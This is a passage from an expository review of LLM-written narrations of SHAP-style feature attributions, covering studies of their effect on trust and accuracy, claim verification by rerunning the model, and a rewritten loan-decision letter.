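The narration also attributes the two negative contributions to "decreases in recent usage". Consumption in the previous week was lower than in the week before it, but at 184.7 kWh it was above the training average of about 177.5 kWh. The attribution assigns −11.8 to the previous week's consumption and has no entry for a decrease. A reader would probably conclude that the household had been using unusually little electricity, which wasn't true of the previous week.

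The last bullet point reads, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a suggested margin of 25 kWh either way. Actual consumption was 208.2 kWh, almost 33 kWh above the forecast. The margin is the model's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical error over many weeks. If errors were normally distributed around zero, about a third of all forecasts would miss by more than this margin.

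This advice comes from the prompt, not from SHAP. The prompt included the model's average errors and stated that the reader needed to know how much confidence to place in the forecast. A narrator that combines this advice with the attribution in one fluent text can make the attribution look like evidence that the forecast is right.

### Four tasks without a detectable gain

Lukassen and colleagues then tested whether such texts help anyone use a forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each narrated all 60 weekly forecasts and also stood in for lay readers as judges, giving 2,730 judgments in total. Every judge received the forecast and the input data, and most also received the SHAP values and the model's average errors. The main comparisons were between judges with only this information and judges with a narration as well.

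In one task, the judges estimated how far the forecast was from actual consumption, choosing among four ranges. The placebo experiment repeated this task with an extra group that received a narration of the wrong week. In another task, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. In the third task, the judges studied five earlier weeks with known errors, with or without narrations, and then estimated the error for a new week without a narration.

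| Task | Correct without narration | Correct with narration | Correct if always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimate the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| estimate the error (placebo experiment) | 45.0% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| estimate the error after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |

None of the differences between the two middle columns is statistically significant. The small loss in the first row may come from the scoring rather than the narrations. Answers that a program couldn't read counted as wrong, and these were more common with a narration (38 of 240) than without (13 of 120). Among the readable answers, both groups were right about 47% of the time.

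According to the last column, which is calculated from the distribution of correct answers, a judge who always answered "medium" would have beaten both groups in all three error-estimation tasks. The judges apparently couldn't learn much about the size of the error from any of the material, so a narration had little room to help. The task with changed inputs is a better test, because there the judges clearly beat the constant answer.

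In that task, the narration multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.37. The true effect could therefore be a moderate loss or a considerable gain. Lukassen and colleagues counted an effect as practically zero only if 95% of its estimated probability fell within a narrow range around no effect. For the narration effects in the four tasks, only 13% to 35% did. So the experiments found no gain in accuracy, but they can't rule one out.

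### Reassurance about corrupted inputs

The fifth experiment did find a significant effect. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs of all 60 forecasts by replacing the previous weeks' consumption with implausible values. They set the most recent week's consumption to about 51 kWh in the cold season and about 328 kWh in the warm season. They then reran XGBoost and TreeSHAP on these inputs and had new narrations written. The judges decided whether each forecast was reliable.

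The judges recognised 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable when given no narration, and 15% when given one. Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o's rate could not fall much, because it caught only 3 of 60 without a narration. With one, it caught 1 of 120.

TreeSHAP computed exact SHAP values for the model and the inputs it received. The forecasts were bad because the inputs were bad, and the attributions correctly described how the model produced those forecasts. If the narrators copied the values accurately, as the researchers assume, both layers were faithful. The experiment therefore tests whether an accurate narration of a bad forecast reassures the judges, and its result is not evidence about unfaithful attributions.

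A lender could face the same problem after a typing error. Suppose a clerk enters an income of €4,000 instead of €40,000. The model returns a very low score, SHAP correctly gives income a large negative contribution, and the narrator accurately writes that income was the main reason. The applicant could spot the mistake if the letter included the income the lender used, but the loan letter above doesn't.

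Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narrators rationalised the strange inputs, describing the contributions as if they made sense instead of pointing out the anomaly. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the narrations made the judges less willing to call any forecast unreliable. On the uncorrupted weeks, where "reliable" was the right answer, narrations raised accuracy from 95.0% to 98.3%, although this difference was not quite significant on its own (p = .08). In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of answering "unreliable" were about three times as high without a narration as with one, for both corrupted and uncorrupted weeks.

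The prompt could be one reason. If it gave the narrator the model's average errors on ordinary weeks, as in the printed example, the narrator could call a forecast fairly trustworthy based on figures that no longer applied. Whatever the reason, someone who relied on such judges would miss more failures. But this experiment doesn't distinguish between text that makes readers more trusting in general and text that hides a particular fault, which are different problems.

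### What the placebo comparison supports

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the mere presence of a narration raises confidence, whatever its content. They base this on the placebo experiment, in which some judges received a narration written for a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without a narration, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one.

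| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| right narration against none | .002 |
| wrong narration against none | .051 |
| right narration against wrong narration | .12 |

Only the first difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The second narrowly misses it, and dismissing it would be a mistake, but the conclusion depends on it. For the third, the researchers couldn't detect a difference between right and wrong narrations, which is weaker than showing that the two have the same effect.

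The averages also combine two judges that behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narration but only to 3.71 with the wrong one, so the content seems to have mattered for this judge. GPT-4o's confidence stayed at 4.00 with the right narration and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one.

The placebo also contained relevant content. It described the same household and model, and may well have repeated the same average errors and advice to trust the forecast. A text about an unrelated subject would be a cleaner control.

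In the first task, the judges' average confidence was 3.33 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs. Adding the SHAP values and average errors raised it to 3.81. Adding the narration raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant (p = .62).

In the placebo experiment, the judges read a narration of the wrong week, which would usually contradict the SHAP values printed just above it. The mismatch had little effect on their accuracy, which was 45.8%, about the same as with no narration. Nobody had asked the judges to look for contradictions, so the result doesn't show whether they could have found them.

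### How people respond to explanations

Language models may react to text differently from people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effects would be larger in people but have not tested this. Experiments with people find that explanatory text raises trust, though most of these experiments use a different kind of explanation.

Truss and colleagues come closest to studying narrated attributions. They showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including SHAP and LIME charts, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

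These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the model. The researchers didn't test whether participants had understood it correctly, or whether the charts were faithful to the models. The prompt also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include accuracy improvements from the source studies alongside its interpretation of the chart. One text reported that heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives people a reason to trust the system whether or not they understand the chart.

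In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people did with a prediction. They had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also read its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

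The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style raised reliance less than the neutral one, so plain, factual prose may reassure readers more. A narrator that follows a lender's style guide would probably write this way.

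In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems too difficult for them to solve, along with a language model's answers, half of which were right. Participants accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when they saw one that argued for the answer. Acceptance rose from 61% to 75% for right answers, but only from about 54% to 58% for wrong ones. These figures only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that such explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The percentages are also rough, since each group had 25 people.

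When the explanation contained arguments both for and against the answer, participants accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Including reasons for doubt may therefore help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from a pre-registered experiment. Explanations increased reliance on answers, including wrong ones, but inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on the wrong ones.

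This bears on whether narration conceals faults. A reader might notice an implausible sign in a SHAP table. If the narrator supplies a sensible reason for the sign, as the narrators of the reversed tables seem to have done, the reader loses that warning. But all three studies used a language model's explanation of its own answer or another model's. None had a separate attribution, so they can't show whether people overlook errors in one.

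### When the attribution itself is unfaithful

Some experiments did vary the quality of the attribution, but without a narrator. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert showed people tweets that a classifier had marked as offensive or harmless. They used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Depending on the group, the screen highlighted the four words that most influenced the classifier's decision, four random words or none.

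The researchers confirmed the difference in fidelity by running the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. The most accurate classifier gave the same answer as for the full tweet in 98% of cases with the decisive words and in 74% with the random ones. The 286 valid participants then rated their trust:

| Classifier accuracy | Decisive words | Random words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
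| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Participants reported less trust with random highlights than with decisive ones only when the classifier was 76% accurate. Those who used the best classifier reported the same trust with either kind of highlight, and more trust without highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that visible mistakes made participants pay more attention. A loan applicant usually can't see whether other decisions were right, so may not be prompted to look more closely.

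Randomly highlighted words are also easy to recognize as errors. Highlighting "the" or "and" looks absurd, whereas an incorrect attribution of −4 for years at an address looks like an ordinary result. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept an explanation that looks meaningful but is unfaithful to the classifier.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) generated explanations that closely matched a model's outputs but did not reflect its biases. Their study with domain experts found that these explanations could lead people to trust a problematic model. An attribution limited to its top three features could have a similar effect if the feature that would raise concern ranked fourth.

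*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the earlier findings on trust as mixed, with incorrect explanations raising it in some studies and nonsensical ones lowering it in others. In one experiment it reviews, which used text to explain the style of buildings, incorrect explanations impaired people's performance both with the AI system and alone afterwards. But the earlier experiments mostly compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, on image tasks where people can fall back on their own intuition.

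### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary attribution fidelity while holding narration fidelity fixed, so the claim that fluent prose hides a bad attribution is plausible but untested. A two-by-two experiment could test it by showing readers a faithful or a faulty attribution as either a chart or a narration.

The lender's model would be suitable because its behaviour is known. All participants would see the same applicant and the same score of 485. Half would get an explanation based on the correct values (−10, −9 and +4), and the other half would get one based on the faulty values (−6, −5 and −4). Both lists have the right total and the same order, so neither looks absurd. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) used a similar approach for images, pairing one strong model's predictions with faithful, spurious or random explanations.

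The researchers would have to check every narration against its table, because narrators sometimes change an implausible sign back, which would give true sentences to readers who are supposed to get false ones. The chart and the text should also contain the same features, numbers and baseline. Invented reasons are best kept to a third format, so that their effect can be measured separately from that of ordinary sentences.

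Participants would also need independent evidence about the model, such as the scores of several similar applicants. Without it, they could detect the fault only by noticing that the sign seems odd. Participants would then predict how the score changes if the applicant's years at the address change to the baseline values. The score actually falls by 4 points on average, but someone who relies on the faulty explanation would predict a rise.

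Let $R$ be the share of people in a group who answer as their explanation implies. The amount of concealment is

$$C = (R_{\text{chart, faithful}} - R_{\text{chart, faulty}}) - (R_{\text{text, faithful}} - R_{\text{text, faulty}})$$

Each bracket measures how much less people rely on the explanation when it is faulty. If the text makes them worse at noticing the fault, the second bracket is smaller and $C$ is positive. Two sets of made-up results show why all four groups are necessary:

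| | Chart | Text that conceals | Text that reassures generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithful attribution | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| faulty attribution | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| difference | 30 points | 10 points | 30 points |

In the middle column, $C$ is 20 points, because readers hardly distinguish a faulty attribution from a faithful one. In the last column, the text raises reliance by 10 points in both rows, and $C$ is zero. An experiment with only faulty attributions would show that text increases reliance in both columns, but it couldn't distinguish the two.

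To have an 80% chance of detecting a $C$ of 20 points at the 5% level, researchers would need about 160 people per group, or 640 in total, if each person made one prediction. That is twice as many as Marusich and colleagues recruited, but each participant could supply more data by judging several applicants. Detecting a $C$ of 10 points would take about four times as many people as detecting one of 20.

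## Checking claims against the model and stating their limits

A lender can catch a false sentence before the letter goes out by changing the application in the way the sentence implies, running its credit model again and seeing whether the score moves. Checking the sentence only against the attribution can't replace this test, because a sentence that repeats a faulty attribution would pass. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that writes explanations of what happens inside a language model and uses fixed rules to compare their claims with the attribution data. Between 87% and 92% of the claims pass, depending on the attribution method.

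Running the model can help catch false sentences, but a true sentence can still mislead an applicant who doesn't know about the baseline or a near-tie. So the letter also has to state its limits.

### Testing a draft claim by claim

Kim and colleagues built a system, Faithful Agentic XAI, that treats a draft explanation as a set of hypotheses about the predictive model. In their main experiment, that model is a neural network that plays Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The language model that explains it has four tools:

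- SHAP
- a summary of the most important moments in the game so far
- a search for changes to the game state that would alter the player's decision
- state editing, which changes the game state and runs the player again

The language model plans which tools to call, reads the results and writes a draft. It then checks the draft as follows:

1. It splits the text into claims that a test could contradict, for example that the player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron.
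2. It traces the evidence for each claim, which may come from running the player, from SHAP or the summary, or only from the language model's general knowledge. It also compares the claim with the current game state, since a draft may call a resource missing that the player already has.
3. For each doubtful claim, it chooses up to three interventions and states in advance which outcome would support the claim and which would contradict it. For the pickaxe, it could remove the iron from the map.
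4. It runs the player on the edited states and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It writes the final text, keeping corroborated claims and removing or rewriting refuted ones. It omits inconclusive claims or words them cautiously.

Only state editing and the search for decision-changing edits may be used to decide whether a claim is true. Kim and colleagues call these tools inherently faithful because running the model determines whether their output is true. The statement "after this edit, the player chooses action $a$" is true exactly when $a = \pi(s')$, where $\pi$ is the player and $s'$ is the edited state. SHAP can be used to propose claims but not to confirm them, and if its results conflict with those of an edit, the final text uses the edit's result. However, an edit shows only what the player does in one altered state, while SHAP can point to a feature that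 nobody had thought of testing.

### The 41-scenario test

Kim and colleagues trained three players with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one loses points for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about them, such as why the player collects wood or when it will sleep. Each system answered every question three times.

To score an answer, the language model Qwen3-32B, which had also written the explanations, read the text and derived five predictions. Each consisted of an edit to the game state and the action that the explanation implied. The researchers then ran the player on the edited states. The score is the share of correct predictions,

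$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat a_j = \pi(s'_j)\bigr]$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted action and the bracket counts as 1 if the player takes it.

| System | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | none |
| language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 506 |
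| language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 5,958 |
| planned draft, no verification | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 14,855 |
| planned draft, generic reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 | not reported |
| planned draft, claims verified | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 38,663 |

Verification scored more than twice as high as the best alternative, and the prose was almost as fluent. The gain was largest for questions beginning with "why", where the score rose from 0.13 to 0.54.

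The row for generic reflection shows that a second draft alone doesn't help. In that version, the language model considered which parts of its draft to keep, revise or remove, but ran no tests. Kim and colleagues also compared three continuations of the same drafts in a single evaluation. The unrevised and reflected drafts both scored 0.18, and the verified ones scored 0.40. Verification beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios, with an average difference of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

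The 0.46 for verified texts and the 0.17 for unverified texts are scores for the evaluator's predictions, not shares of true sentences. Even if "The player collects wood whenever it can" is true, it may lead the evaluator to predict a step left when the player steps right. A false sentence can also lead to a correct prediction by luck. Because the predictions come from the explanation itself, a text that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a whole strategy. The equal informativeness scores suggest that the verified texts didn't score higher by saying less, although a language model assigned the informativeness scores too.

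Part of the gain may come from the check resembling the test, since a verified text can report what happened after particular edits and the evaluator then asks what happens after edits. On tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave a weight of 0.3 to predictions that only copied an edit from the text, but they describe no such discount for the game. They also acknowledge that they never gave a system the same number of extra model runs without tying them to claims, so some of the improvement might come from having more information about the player's behaviour.

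With a smaller language model as evaluator, the verified texts scored 0.28 and the next best 0.17, so the ranking stayed the same, though the size of the advantage changed. The evaluation involved no people, so it is still unknown whether a person could predict the player better after reading a verified text.

### Small gains on familiar tables

Verification achieved much less in the tabular part of the study, which is the part more similar to a credit model. On the diabetes, credit and reoffending data, verified texts scored 0.70 and unverified ones 0.71. TalkToModel, an earlier conversational system, scored 0.65. All three scored below the language model without tools, which reached 0.74 on general knowledge alone.

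On the models that Kim and colleagues retrained without the most important feature, verified texts scored 0.71 and unverified ones 0.67, a small difference for a test with so few questions. The score of the language model without tools fell, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The score is 0.68 in the text and 0.60 in the results table, while the three dataset scores in the appendix average 0.63. For the reoffending data, it is 0.54 in the text, as mentioned earlier, and 0.44 in the appendix. All of these values are lower than before the removal, so it is more certain that the score fell than how much it fell.

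Several differences between the experiments could explain why verification helped less here. The tabular runs used a smaller language model, which may have designed worse tests. The drafts may also have contained fewer false claims to remove, since attributions for tree-based classifiers are often easier to get right than those for a game-playing network. A lender shouldn't expect as much improvement as in the game.

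Checking claims may not need the whole system either. A language model that plans, drafts and verifies uses 2.6 times as many tokens as one that stops at the draft, because each stage resends the growing conversation. Most claims in a loan letter have a standard form, such as "this feature raised your score". Once a program has extracted them, ordinary code could choose the edits and run the credit model, which would take almost no compute.

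### One run of the lender's model

Suppose one typical value of each feature gives the same scores as the averages in the table of expected scores. The faulty software has returned −4 for years at address, and the letter states that those years lowered the score by 4 points. If this were true, the same applicant would score 489 with a typical number of years. The lender changes only that entry, runs the model and gets 481.

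The result contradicts the sentence and exactly matches the correct letter, in which the years at the address raised the score by 4 points. A single run of the model therefore reveals an error that a comparison with the faulty table can't.

Other sentences need more than one run of the model to check. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP values for features inside the language model GPT-2 with the effects of switching those features off or amplifying them. They argue that an attribution can get a feature's importance right without getting its direction right, so each needs its own test, and that agreement between attributions can't replace intervening on the features. GPT-2 is very different from a credit model, but the loan letter also makes claims about both importance ("main reason") and direction ("lowered").

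The letter's claims about the direction in which income and missed payments affect the score pass the check, because replacing either entry with a typical value raises the score. The sizes of the effects are harder to test, because changing both entries together raises the score by six points more than the sum of the two separate changes. SHAP assigns three of these points to each feature, but another rule could assign all six to income. Running the model cannot show which division is right, because it returns only scores.

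Interactions cause more trouble when the claim is about a decision. The lender might decline everyone below 490, or everyone below 495:

| Application | Score | Decision with a cutoff of 490 | Decision with a cutoff of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| as submitted | 485 | refusal | refusal |
| typical income | 492 | approval | refusal |
| typical payment record | 491 | approval | refusal |
| both typical | 504 | approval | approval |

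With a cutoff of 490, changing either the income entry or the missed payments entry would have led to approval, so "we declined you because of your income" passes the test, and so does the same sentence about missed payments. A letter that gave only one of these reasons would also pass, even though it left out the other. With a cutoff of 495, neither change alone reverses the refusal. Kim and colleagues count a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged, so under their rule the lender would delete both reasons, even though together they caused the refusal.

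The language model is instructed not to treat a claim as proven just because a few tests failed to contradict it. When features interact, a failed test doesn't necessarily disprove a claim either. Testing income, missed payments and both together takes three runs, the most the system allows for one claim. Testing every combination of three reasons takes seven runs, and testing every combination of twenty features takes over a million, so the lender can thoroughly test only the reasons the letter names.

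Each test also has the baseline problem, since somebody has to decide what a typical income is. If the edit creates an unrealistic applicant, the result fails the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set for interventions. Some claims can't be tested by any edit. The remark that a modest income leaves little room for an unexpected bill is about borrowers, so no run of the credit model can confirm it, and the safest choice is to leave it out.

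### Judging an attribution without running the model

A simpler check is to show the attribution to a capable language model and ask how faithful it is. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4 in *XAI-Arena*. They generated explanations with SHAP, LIME and three other methods for four types of predictive model, and GPT-5.4 rated each one from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness. The prompt named the dataset, the type of model and the explanation method, but GPT-5.4 couldn't run the predictive model.

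For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared the faithfulness ratings with measurements:

| Measurement | Rank correlation with the faithfulness rating |
|---|---|
| change in the model's output as the top-ranked features are deleted | −0.127 |
| stability of the ranking when the input changes slightly | 0.749 |
| overlap of the top features when the input changes slightly | 0.664 |

Of the three measures, only the deletion test checks whether the attribution matches the model's behaviour, and the ratings hardly correlated with it. They correlated strongly with stability, but an attribution can be stable even if it is consistently wrong. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this correlation may partly reflect a difference between methods, since SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and got higher ratings.

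The rest of their data supports this reading. Differences between the five explanation methods accounted for an estimated 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4's input included the method's name, so the ratings may have reflected the method's reputation. Repeating the experiment with the names removed, or with the names of SHAP and LIME swapped, would help test this. The near-zero correlation between the ratings and the deletion tests doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because deletion tests have weaknesses too, but it gives a lender no reason to rely on the ratings.

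The researchers also report a correlation of 0.693 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people. It comes from only four explanation texts, each rated on eight qualities, for one customer of a phone company. The correlation across all eight qualities can be high simply because people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness. For how well an explanation supports action, their rankings of the four texts were nearly opposite. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the participants could run the model. They saw only the text, so their agreement is evidence about plausibility.

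A judge in this position has little chance of telling the lender's correct attribution from the faulty one, since both have the same total and order. The judge might find it odd that a long stay at one address counts against an applicant, but it would have to guess whether this comes from the software or the credit model. Language models are more useful for designing the test, as in Faithful Agentic XAI, where the predictive model's output decides the result.

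### Which limits belong in the text

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They base it on the claim that every attribution depends on choices that can't be seen in the numbers. They group these choices into five kinds: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which altered inputs count as nearby, the path between the reference and the input, and the quantity that a method passes back through a network. The last two concern methods for neural networks. The SHAP values in a letter depend mainly on the meaning of absence and the comparison group, while LIME weights depend mainly on which altered inputs count as nearby.

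Sarpong and Commey accept that income contributes −10 against one baseline and +10 against another, but they fault a researcher who doesn't name the baseline or who presents the result as the only correct answer. The original loan letter fails this standard because it gives "the average of 500" without specifying whose average it is. For tabular models, they recommend using interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when features depend on each other in a meaningful way. That default suits a letter that applicants will read as a description of the lender's model.

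They also list three kinds of causal sentence that have appeared in published work and that no standard attribution supports without strong further assumptions. In the loan example, these would be:

| Sentence | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "Your income caused your low score." | runs of the model with other incomes |
| "One more unit of income would change your score by 10 points." | a run with one more unit |
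| "Low income matters more than missed payments for default." | a study of borrowers |

Their warning is right about the attribution alone. But the lender can test the first two sentences on its own model, so it doesn't have to avoid every causal statement about the score. Running the model can't support the third sentence, which is about why people fail to repay.

When SHAP and LIME conflict, Sarpong and Commey advise comparing the choices behind each method. They also advise the lender to confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features, and to measure each method's sampling error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains after all these steps counts as a real disagreement. Few will remain, so the letter can usually state both results without mentioning a dispute, as in the earlier example of the €40,000 income.

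### Putting uncertainty into words

A narrator that receives an interval still has to put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine language models on a similar task. They simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each prediction was a list of 100 probabilities, clustered tightly or loosely around a value between 5% and 95%. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

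The calibration score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if stronger phrases go with larger numbers and the language model uses the whole range of phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and it always chose the same phrase for the same input. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and none of the nine language models exceeded 0.40. Most of them called nearly everything "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however widely the probabilities spread.

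The researchers then put the two summary numbers behind each simulation into the prompt, so the language models no longer had to work them out from the list. The scores didn't improve, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words. A lender that adds a standard error to the prompt may therefore still not get an accurate sentence about it.

The uncertainty scores probably understate how well the phrases would work in practice. The researchers ranked the predictions by a concentration parameter, but the spread also depends on how likely the event is. When they ranked by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The simulated predictions were also all fairly precise. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation ranges from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points, and a cautious person might reasonably call both ends "somewhat certain".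 Even so, if the same phrase covers that whole range, readers can't tell which predictions are more precise.

These results concern the probability of an event, not the uncertainty of an attribution. Until somebody tests the latter, the lender can let ordinary code choose the wording. The code inserts "they matter about equally" if a test can't separate the two largest contributions, and "the main reason" otherwise. The narrator has to keep this phrase, and a program can check that it does.

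### A warning outside the narration

After narrations of corrupted electricity data made language-model judges less likely to notice the corruption, Lukassen and colleagues suggested that the application show warnings separately from the narration. A program would compare each input with the range of values in the training data and show an alert before the text, so readers would be warned of an anomaly even if the narration made it sound plausible.

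For the clerk who enters €4,000 instead of €40,000, the alert might read: "The income on this application, €4,000, is lower than on 99% of our applications. Please check it." The loan officer sees this and can correct the entry before anyone reads an explanation of the resulting score.

The proposal is untested, and simple limits would miss some errors. Weekly electricity use of 328 kWh may be normal in winter but absurd in summer, so a program that ignores the season could accept it in summer. It could also accept the 22-year-old with 30 years at one address, because each value is normal on its own.

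Range checks can't detect faulty attribution software either, because the inputs are normal. The lender would need a separate alert, triggered when the result of an edit contradicts a sentence. It should go to the lender's staff, since an applicant can't act on a failed software test. Showing the applicant a green "verified" label would be a mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that people may take the word as a guarantee and relax their oversight, although the tests cover only particular claims under particular edits.

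Lukassen and colleagues also mention designs that make readers think before they accept an explanation, such as presenting an argument for the opposite view. They haven't tried these with narrated attributions. A similar design for applicants could invite them to check the listed income and payment record before reading the reasons.

### The loan letter, rewritten

With the model runs and the sampling intervals from the earlier examples, the lender could send this letter:

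> Your score is 485, and the average for all our applicants is 500. The main reasons for the difference are your income and your missed payments, which matter about equally. We ran our scoring model again with changes to your application, keeping everything else the same. You would score 492 with a typical income, 491 with a typical payment record and 504 with both. With a typical number of years at one address, you would score 481, so your own years there count in your favour. We chose these reasons with a method called SHAP, which compared you with all our applicants. It estimated that your income lowered your score by 10 points (likely range 6 to 14), your missed payments lowered it by 9 (5 to 13) and your years at your address raised it by 4 (0 to 8). Another method could divide the points differently.

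The letter names the comparison group and no longer ranks income above missed payments because of a one-point difference. It also drops "a little below" and "another 9", which the attribution didn't support. Anyone with access to the model can confirm the four listed scores. SHAP still matters because it determined which features the lender tested. If SHAP had missed an important feature, every sentence in the list could be true and the letter would still omit a main reason.

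This takes about 160 words, compared with 47 in the original. That is well within the 250-word limit Van den Bulck and colleagues set for their narrators, but an applicant who wants to know why the score is low now has to read a list of hypothetical scores, and some will stop after the second paragraph. The last paragraph also raises a new question, because a typical income adds 7 points in the list while SHAP gives income 10. Explaining the difference would take a few sentences about interactions, which most applicants don't expect or need.

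The lender could move the last paragraph to a separate page or provide it on request. This would shorten the letter to about 100 words and remove the conflicting numbers. The applicant would lose little, because "they matter about equally" already covers what the overlapping ranges mean for deciding what to change. An auditor or a lawyer would want the full version. Faithful Agentic XAI can also adapt its text to the reader. In one example, Kim and colleagues specified a reader who wanted a simple answer, and the system still ran its tests but left out the details.

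Shortening the letter further would mean removing the comparison group or the near-tie, both of which affect what an applicant does next. The name of the method doesn't affect that, so it is easier to leave out. Only a test with applicants can show whether they understand the longer letter better than the short one.
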